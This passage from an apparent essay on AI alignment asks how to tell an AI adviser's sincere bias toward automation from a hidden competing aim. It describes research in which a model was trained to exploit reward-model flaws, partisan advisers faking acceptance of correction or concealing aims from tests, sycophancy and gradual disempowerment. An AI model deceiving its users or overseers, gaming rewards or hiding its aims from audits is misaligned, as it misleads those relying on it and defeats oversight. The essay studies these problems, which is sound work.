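The predictable-error argument relies on this difference, but the test can easily condemn an honest adviser if the evidence is thin. Suppose the mistaken adviser thinks that its estimates are about right on average, but that they could lean either way with a standard deviation of 5 points. The results of individual projects vary around their true worth with a standard deviation of 20. If $n$ past projects turned out 10 points worse than it predicted on average, probability theory tells it to lower its estimate by

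$$10 \times \frac{n}{n+16}$$

The adviser's estimate should fall from 60 to 58 after 4 projects and to 55, the manager's threshold, after 16. It should take about 100 projects to bring the estimate down to 51. An adviser that still recommends delegation after seeing four disappointing projects may therefore be reasoning well.

The test can also mistake a competing aim for a false belief. A sycophantic adviser may lower its estimate because the manager sounds displeased. To check for this, researchers could show the adviser a long record of errors in some trials and only a complaint in others. An adviser that aims for accuracy should respond much more to the record, while one that aims to please may respond to both.

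A partisan adviser could also pretend to accept the correction. To check for this, a tester could put the evidence in the adviser's background material and ask about a different department in a conversation that doesn't look like a test.

A more direct version of the test leaves the adviser nothing to estimate. The manager could state that an independent audit has set the value of delegating at 50, and that she should delegate only if the value is above 55. A mistaken adviser that accepts the audit should advise against delegating, while a partisan adviser would still want to recommend it. But recommending it would openly contradict the figures, so a sensible partisan adviser would advise against delegating in this case and wait for one with vaguer figures.

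### Whether the adviser finds new ways to the same end

A habit should appear mainly in situations like those that produced it, whereas an aim can also affect behaviour in situations that training never covered, if the model sees another way to achieve the aim. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) used this difference in work that deliberately gave a model a hidden objective.

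Researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during post-training. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit all but five of these flaws, and it exploited those five as well. Separate habits can't easily explain this, because training had never rewarded the model for exploiting them. It seemed to have learned something more general, roughly to do whatever reward models score highly. Alternatively, it might have learned from the documents how such a model is supposed to behave and imitated that behaviour.

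The researchers then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, without telling them the objective. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and didn't find it. The claims manager is in the same position as the fourth team.

False beliefs generalise too, as the ones that Slocum and colleagues planted did. The mistaken adviser might overrate automation when it drafts a budget or comments on a job advertisement, so finding the bias in many new places is weak evidence of a competing aim. An audit would need to use situations where an adviser that believes in delegation would act differently from one that only wants it.

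A proposed trial is one such situation. Suppose the manager can have an independent team test the AI system on last year's claims for a small fee. The mistaken adviser expects the system to do well, so the result gives it no reason to oppose the trial. The partisan adviser expects a score of 50, below the manager's threshold, so it has a reason to talk her out of the trial or to suggest measuring only speed. If an adviser does several things of this kind, such as also proposing a contract that is hard to cancel, a competing aim explains its behavior much better than a false belief. A single objection is weak evidence, because a very confident mistaken adviser might think the trial a waste of money.

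Researchers could also look for effects on subjects unrelated to delegation. As the title of *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) puts it, training language models against their own beliefs can induce misalignment. Its design includes answers based on a false claim and control answers based on the true events, both written as plain, confident replies to a user. If such training does have wider effects, a developer that rewarded the adviser for enthusiastic claims it didn't believe may have made it less honest in general. Unusual dishonesty about other subjects would then count against the explanation that the adviser is sincerely mistaken, though it wouldn't show that the adviser wants work delegated.

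### Which results would justify a verdict

No single test distinguishes a mistaken adviser from a partisan one, but the tests fail for different reasons, so a combination can be fairly convincing. In the table's example, delegating is actually worth 50, but the adviser gives advice as if it were worth 60.

| Estimate when nothing rides on it | After strong evidence of its bias | In new situations | Best verdict |
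|---|---|---|---|
| About 60, and consistent | Estimate and advice both correct themselves | Accepts fair trials | Honest error |
| About 50 | Still recommends delegation | Finds new ways to promote it | Competing aim |
| About 50 | Still recommends delegation | Only repeats its usual enthusiasm | A habit, an instruction or indifference to truth |
| About 60, and consistent | Neither changes | Accepts fair trials | Undecided |
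| Varies from one conversation to the next | Varies | Varies | None |

Concluding that the adviser has a competing aim requires all three results in that row. An accurate private estimate rules out a false belief about the value of delegation, and the failure to respond to evidence shows that something else keeps the advice from changing. Finding new ways to promote delegation distinguishes an aim from a habit. Evaluators should also check the system prompt, because a vendor's instruction to promote its product could produce the same pattern. In that case, the adviser may be carrying out the vendor's aim and have none of its own.

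In the undecided row, the adviser may be unable to use the evidence, may have a reasonable prior belief that outweighs it, or may be a motivated reasoner. Showing it equally strong evidence in the opposite direction would help to rule out inability. It would help less to distinguish a strong prior belief from motivated reasoning, which was also the hardest case for the psychologists. In the last row, the adviser's estimate changes with each conversation, so the adviser may have no settled belief or aim for a test to find.

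Several results that suggest a competing aim are much stronger evidence than one if they are independent. Suppose 5% of advisers have a competing aim, and each of three results is five times as likely from such an adviser as from any other. One result raises the probability of a competing aim to about 21%, and all three raise it to about 87%. But if a single innocent cause, such as a misunderstood instruction, would produce all three results, they are little stronger as evidence than one.

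A finding of honest error is less secure than the table suggests, because a partisan adviser that recognised every test could give the same answers as a mistaken one. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no further questioning could exclude this. The finding therefore assumes that the adviser isn't capable or careful enough to do so. That assumption is easier to defend if auditors have also examined the adviser's training data and internal states, as the three successful teams did. The manager might catch a clumsy partisan by asking her adviser for estimates, showing it evidence and proposing a trial. If she finds nothing, she can say that she has no evidence of a competing aim, but she can't yet conclude that the error is honest.

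## What depends on the classification

The manager may have to act without knowing whether her adviser's error is honest. The answer matters much more for how to correct the bias than for whether she should rely on the advice, since a sincere adviser can mislead her as badly as a partisan one. Responsibility for the bias is largely a separate question, because it depends on what the developer knew and did.

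### Whether an aligned adviser would warn us

Some researchers worry that people could lose control of society to AI without any AI trying to take it. Companies and governments would hand AI one task after another because each step looked worthwhile, until people had little influence left. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on this scenario, finds most versions of it unconvincing unless AI is misaligned. It argues that a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and that if those people have solved alignment, they can have truthful assistants that warn them when their actions are leading to catastrophe. They would want such assistants, and they are few enough to coordinate a response.

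Other sceptics make the point more broadly. Shareholders and board members also want to keep their power, so they would ask an AI what a change to their company would do to them. They would get useful advice unless the AI deliberately misled them or only pretended to try. The argument has four steps:

1. Before giving up control, people will ask an AI what is likely to happen.
2. An intent-aligned AI will try to tell them.
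3. If they are about to lose control, the AI will see it coming.
4. People who hear the warning will act on it, because they want to keep their power.

Most objections are to the first and last steps. Suppose one firm tells its AI to make the firm as powerful as possible, and a rival gives the same instruction but adds that its human managers must stay in charge. If the condition slows the rival down, the first firm wins, even if both AIs gave accurate warnings. The sceptics answer that the condition needn't slow the rival much, since an aligned AI can compete just as hard and let people decide later how to use the gains.

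Another reply is that many AIs will serve institutions, not the people who nominally run them. A government's AI might tell an official that the state needs drastic reform and then decline to help, because the AI's overseers wouldn't allow it. People may also prefer not to hear bad news, and an AI that follows their preferences might not tell them.

The manager's adviser shows that the third step can also fail. Suppose it warns her whenever it estimates that a project has more than a 10% chance of going badly wrong. The true chance is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, but the adviser underrates the odds by a factor of three. Its estimate is therefore 1 to 12, or about 8%, and it gives no warning. It is sincerely trying to tell her what she needs to know. Other firms that consult the same model about similar projects won't get a warning either.

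A sceptic could reply that a bias of this size hides only moderate dangers. If the true chance of disaster were 50%, the same adviser would put it at 25% and speak up. This is a good reply for sudden, obvious disasters, but a weaker one for a gradual loss of control, in which each decision may be finely balanced.

Suppose the manager considers delegating 20 tasks, one at a time. Each delegation would leave the firm 2 points worse off, partly because fewer people would still understand the work. An unbiased adviser whose estimates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points would wrongly recommend about 7 of the 20, and the firm would lose about 14 points. An adviser that overrates every delegation by exactly 5 points would see all 20 as beneficial, so it would recommend them all and have no reason to warn her, and the firm would lose 40 points. Both advisers have the same mean squared error,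 but the biased one does almost three times as much damage.

A bias toward delegation also weakens a safeguard against honest errors. Shah expected a well-meaning system to do limited damage because it would listen when people complained, but each delegation may remove someone who would have noticed the problem. An adviser that overrates AI may then recommend another AI when the manager asks who should check the first one's decisions on claims.

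*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives two reasons to think people could still recover. Because the process is gradual, they could study it as it happened and respond better than they could today. They would also have millions of AIs working on alignment, so systems that began only somewhat aligned might improve one another. Both reasons apply when the problem is a false belief, since a sincere adviser should give it up when the evidence is good enough. But that evidence may be slow to arrive. For example, a firm that automates its claims department never finds out how the department would have done with its old staff.

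The essay also describes a world in which its argument would fail. People there increasingly choose AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks. These AIs are accurate about things their users can check, so users dismiss studies showing that the AIs are unreliable about the future. The essay calls itself very rough notes and treats this scenario as a possibility to explore, not a forecast. It guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

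A bias that comes from the developer could have a similar effect on people who do want the truth. The manager would gladly switch to a more accurate adviser, but she can't easily tell which one that is. An adviser could earn her trust by being good at arithmetic and insurance law while overrating automation, a subject on which she can't check its judgment.

One could respond that an AI isn't aligned unless it foresees such dangers, as Dai's broader definition might require. The claim that aligned AI would warn us would then be almost true by definition, but it would be much harder to show that any AI was aligned. Under Christiano's definition, alignment is easier to establish but guarantees less. Some people in this debate instead call an AI "aligned" if it does what its developer wants and approves of. An adviser could be aligned in that sense while deliberately steering the manager toward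 its developer's products.

If we classify the adviser's bias as a fault of competence, we can keep calling the adviser intent-aligned, but we can no longer rely on it for warnings about delegation. This is an example of Dai's worry that the classification would make serious problems sound less urgent.

### Which remedy would work

The manager can correct for a known bias without knowing its cause. If her adviser overrates delegation by 10 points, she can subtract 10 from its estimates, or delegate only when an estimate is above 65 instead of 55. This works with a mistaken adviser as long as its belief stays the same, but a partisan adviser that found out about the discount could get around it by reporting 70.

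The discount also fails with a sycophantic adviser. Suppose the adviser overrates delegation by 20 points when a manager sounds keen but rates it accurately when she sounds doubtful. Its average bias is 10 points, but subtracting 10 leaves the keen manager's figure 10 points too high and the doubtful manager's 10 points too low.

A developer has more options, but what works depends on the cause of the bias:

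| Cause | Better information | A changed training signal | Removing an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Works if the adviser accepts the evidence | May change the advice but not the belief | Works if the instruction contained the false claim |
| Indifference to truth | Has little effect | The most promising remedy, if the signal rewards accuracy | Works if the instruction discouraged candour |
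| Competing aim | Has little effect on the aim | May remove the aim or teach the adviser to hide it | Works if the aim came from the instruction |

If the adviser holds a false belief, the developer could correct it by adding accounts of failed automation projects to the training text. Slocum and colleagues' method of planting false beliefs should work at least as well for true ones. Telling raters to mark down enthusiasm is riskier, because it might teach an honest adviser to say things it doesn't believe. The adviser might learn to say 50 while still believing 60, and then use 60 wherever nobody had rated its answers, such as in a staffing budget.

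A better signal would reward accurate forecasts. Suppose a share $p$ of automation projects succeed, and the adviser gives every project a chance $q$ of success. Its average squared error is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$

The average squared error is smallest when the forecast $q$ equals the true success rate $p$. If half of all projects succeed, an adviser that forecasts 80% has an average squared error of 0.34, while one that forecasts 50% has 0.25. Training to reduce this error would therefore lower the 80% estimate. It would also reward an indifferent adviser for tracking the truth, at least when it makes forecasts.

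The signal is reliable only if the record of outcomes is. In the earlier example, 80% of the projects that firms had written about were successes. Scored against those projects, the adviser that predicts 80% has an error of 0.16, and the one that predicts 50% still has an error of 0.25. Training would then reward the false belief. To correct it, the developer would need results from projects chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out.

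A competing aim is harder to remove. Better information about automation might only help the adviser argue for it more persuasively. A changed training signal could weaken the aim, but it could also teach the adviser to give accurate estimates only when it expects someone to check them. The developer would see the same improvement either way, so fixing the bias through training destroys some of the evidence of its cause.

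This suggests trying the easiest remedy first. Whoever wrote the system prompt can remove a suspect instruction in minutes and restore it if nothing changes. If the bias persists, the developer can show the adviser good evidence of its errors, and retrain it only if that fails too. Changing one thing at a time also lets the developer see which change worked.

A developer can remove a fault without diagnosing it by going back to an earlier model. OpenAI did this with the sycophantic GPT-4o when it couldn't have been sure how each change had contributed. However, this works only if the earlier model doesn't have the fault. If models tend to favor AI because of the text they all learn from, the developer may not have such a model.

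None of these remedies changes why the developer might have allowed the bias. Removing a developer's interest in selling AI wouldn't correct a false belief its model already had, just as banning commissions wouldn't change the advice of financial advisers who believe in their funds. But if the interest remains, it can influence how the developer trains the next model, even after someone has corrected this one.

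### Duties of care and loyalty

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must put the people she serves first. Those people depend on an expert whose work they can't easily check, so ordinary honesty in business doesn't protect them enough. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that AI systems designed to behave like human advisers should meet the same standard. They have no such duty now, so an assistant could put an advertiser first without telling the user.

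A fiduciary's two central duties, care and loyalty, resemble the split between competence and motivation. Care requires her to use informed and competent judgement. Loyalty requires her to serve the other person's interests and not put her own, or a third party's, ahead of them. Erickson points out that someone can make an honest mistake and still be a fiduciary, since parents are fiduciaries to their children and few people expect parents to be perfect.

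But loyalty depends on more than motives. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives the example of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she profits. She has breached her duty even if she meant well and the venture succeeds. Her fault is deciding under a conflict of interest, because the beneficiaries can't rely on judgement formed that way.

The financial advisers who put their own savings into the funds they sold were probably sincere, and a sincere belief can make an adviser intent-aligned. But they also earned commissions on those funds, and their sincerity didn't remove that conflict of interest. If they had owed their clients a fiduciary duty, sincerity alone wouldn't have cleared them of disloyalty.

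Lange places these duties on the developer, and Erickson also allows that they could fall on the companies that design and deploy a system. Placing the duties on companies avoids the question of whether a language model can have duties to anyone. On Lange's account, a developer takes on the duties by designing a system that presents itself as acting for the user and invites the user to rely on it. A general-purpose assistant can qualify if someone uses it for months, customizes it and entrusts it with personal information. A tool for a single session invites much less reliance.

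On this account, the developer may therefore owe the manager little if she asks one question about automation, but it probably owes her more if she has worked with the adviser all year. A vendor that writes the system prompt would share these duties, since they fall on whoever controls the system. Lange leaves open the case of people who use an assistant because their employer requires it, and the manager may be one of them.

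### When a poor measure becomes disloyal

Lange distinguishes three kinds of measure a developer might use to improve its model. A measure of real benefit to users creates no conflict. User satisfaction is an imperfect substitute for benefit, so relying on it is at first a failure of care. It can become a failure of loyalty if the developer knows the measure is misleading users but keeps it because correcting it would reduce engagement. A measure tied to keeping customers or making money from them creates a conflict from the start.

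The same bias toward delegation could fall into any of these categories. Suppose raters liked enthusiastic answers about AI, and the adviser learned to overrate automation. If the developer didn't know, it may have failed to take enough care. If it found out and left the bias alone to protect its sales, it would also have been disloyal. If it had chosen its models partly by how much work customers delegated to them, it would have had a conflict of interest before anyone measured a bias. The adviser could give the manager the same recommendation, with the same sincerity, in all of these cases.

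Care also includes a duty to look for harmful patterns. On Lange's account, a developer that could detect such a pattern but doesn't look for it is at fault, whether or not its decisions happen to be right. This duty suits systematic bias well because the developer can compare thousands of recommendations, while the manager sees only one, which could be reasonable by itself. The developer could also run tests with recorded answers, such as the salary estimates that showed models favouring AI jobs.

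The law usually limits how much a fiduciary must investigate, and a developer might say that a test is too expensive. Lange wants independent reviewers to examine such claims, with access to the training data and the developer's own cost estimates. He also wouldn't let a developer avoid the duty by deliberately building a system that it couldn't monitor. For advice on delegation, however, the developer would need to know how the projects turned out as well as monitor conversations, and only its customers have that information.

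The duty of loyalty is harder to apply because Lange describes it in two ways. In one place, a conflict of interest is itself a breach, whether or not it causes harm. Elsewhere, the developer may have commercial interests as long as it doesn't put them ahead of the user's. Taken literally, the first description means that every company that sells AI breaches the duty whenever its models advise on delegation, because it earns more when customers delegate more. The trustee example suggests a more workable reading, in which a developer breaches the duty when the conflict influences decisions that affect users.

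According to Lange, a developer should eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it should neutralise the conflict so that it doesn't affect decisions, and if that also fails, it should stop the activity. An AI company can hardly eliminate its interest in selling AI, but it could do several things to neutralise it:

- make the staff responsible for engagement figures separate from those who train and evaluate the model;
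- let independent reviewers check its training methods against users' interests;
- record the reasons for decisions that affect users;
- make particular people answerable for those decisions.

Lange thinks neutralising the conflict is harder for AI companies than for financial advisers, because engagement measures are closely tied to what training rewards. This may be less of a problem for delegation. A developer could sell automation without using figures on how much work customers automate to train its model or decide which model to release. But if the bias came from raters' enthusiasm for AI, separating the sales staff from those decisions wouldn't remove it.

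### Disclosing the conflict and the correction

Disclosure is another partial remedy. Erickson proposes that an assistant funded by payday lenders should say so when a user asks about small-business loans. The manager's adviser could tell her that its developer profits from automation. This would be more useful when she asks her question than in the terms of service, because users forget early warnings or assume that the present conversation is an exception, as Lange argues about sycophancy. But she still wouldn't know whether the adviser was biased, or by how much. She might discount good advice too heavily or decide that such an open adviser must be fair.

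A developer may also need to disclose that it has corrected a bias. Suppose the manager has learned to subtract 10 points from the model's estimates, and the developer fixes the model without telling her. A task truly worth 60 now gets an estimate of 60. She reduces that to 50, below her threshold of 55, and keeps a task she should have delegated. The duty of candour, which Lange adds to care and loyalty, would require the developer to tell her about the change in advance and explain it.

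Lange's fourth duty, good faith, limits a developer's reasons for changing a system that people already rely on. A developer might retrain the adviser to resist delegation because it believes people ought to keep their work. On this account, that could breach the duty even if the developer announced the change and was right about what is good for people, because users hadn't authorised it to impose that view. Correcting an inaccurate estimate is easier to justify, since the manager asked for an accurate one.

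These arguments concern what developers ought to owe their users, not what current law requires. Lange acknowledges objections to broader proposals to make digital companies fiduciaries. Critics say that conflicts of interest are built into the companies' business, that the duties would be hard to enforce at such a scale, and that calling companies fiduciaries could displace stronger regulation. Lange applies the idea more narrowly, to extended use of AI assistants, and intends it to complement regulation. The narrower scope helps with the objection about conflicts of interest only if companies can keep their commercial interests out of training.

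### Judging the developer and the model together

Lange offers the fiduciary duties as criteria of alignment for the relationship between developer and user. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) describe alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. Lange reports that they call it "Type 4 misalignment" when an AI system advances the developer's interests at the user's expense, and that they think standard accounts of alignment have tended to overlook it. According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Geoff Keeling* page, they argue that aligning AI with human intentions doesn't give AI systems enough guidance. The abstract of a talk by Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, presents the account's ability to identify previously underappreciated ways for AI systems to become misaligned as one of its strengths.

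*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the same four parties. It counts an AI system as misaligned if the system disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense, for example by manipulating the user to serve the developer's goals. The word "disproportionately" matters because a fair arrangement may sometimes favour the developer. For example, an assistant that refuses to help a user break into the developer's computers isn't misaligned.

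Read literally, this standard applies whether or not the AI system is trying to favour anyone. The manager's adviser could therefore be intent-aligned in Christiano's sense but misaligned by this standard, if its false belief regularly leads customers to buy more of the developer's services than they should. A single mistaken recommendation wouldn't show this, but a steady bias could.

The standard also gives odd results if it depends only on who benefits. Suppose the manager takes the advice and buys her automation from a rival company. The adviser made the same error for the same reason, but its developer gained nothing from it. Whether the adviser counts as misaligned would then depend on the market for insurance software. This makes the standard more useful for judging how a product treats its users than for working out what the model is trying to do.

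One could instead keep Christiano's definition and apply it to a larger system. He did something like this when he called the combined system in Dai's example unaligned, even though the human imitation in it meant no harm. By the same reasoning, a developer and its sincere model could together be trying to get work delegated to AI.

The test of whether an adviser finds new ways to the same end can also be applied to the company, by looking at how it responds to the bias. Suppose a new version of the model gives more accurate advice, sales of automation fall, and the developer restores the bias. If the developer later loses that method and finds another, such as a new system prompt, the company and the model are together behaving as though they aimed to sell automation. The model itself may only hold a false belief that happens to be profitable.

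The company could also behave this way without anyone deciding that it should, if staff kept whichever model had the best usage figures. Training can give a model a profitable habit through similar unplanned selection, and the same caution applies to both cases. Before saying that the company is trying to promote delegation, we would want to know what it does when someone shows it the bias.

For a few days, OpenAI and its sycophantic GPT-4o update together produced flattery that appealed to users, but the company soon began withdrawing the update. The episode is better evidence that OpenAI had failed to test for sycophancy than that it was organised to flatter its users. A company that had known about the flattery for a year and kept it for the sake of usage would be harder to defend.

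So the manager can describe her adviser as sincere and the product as working against her without contradicting herself. The first description would help an engineer decide whether to correct the model's information or its training. The second would give her a reason to complain to the developer or to get advice from someone who doesn't sell AI.
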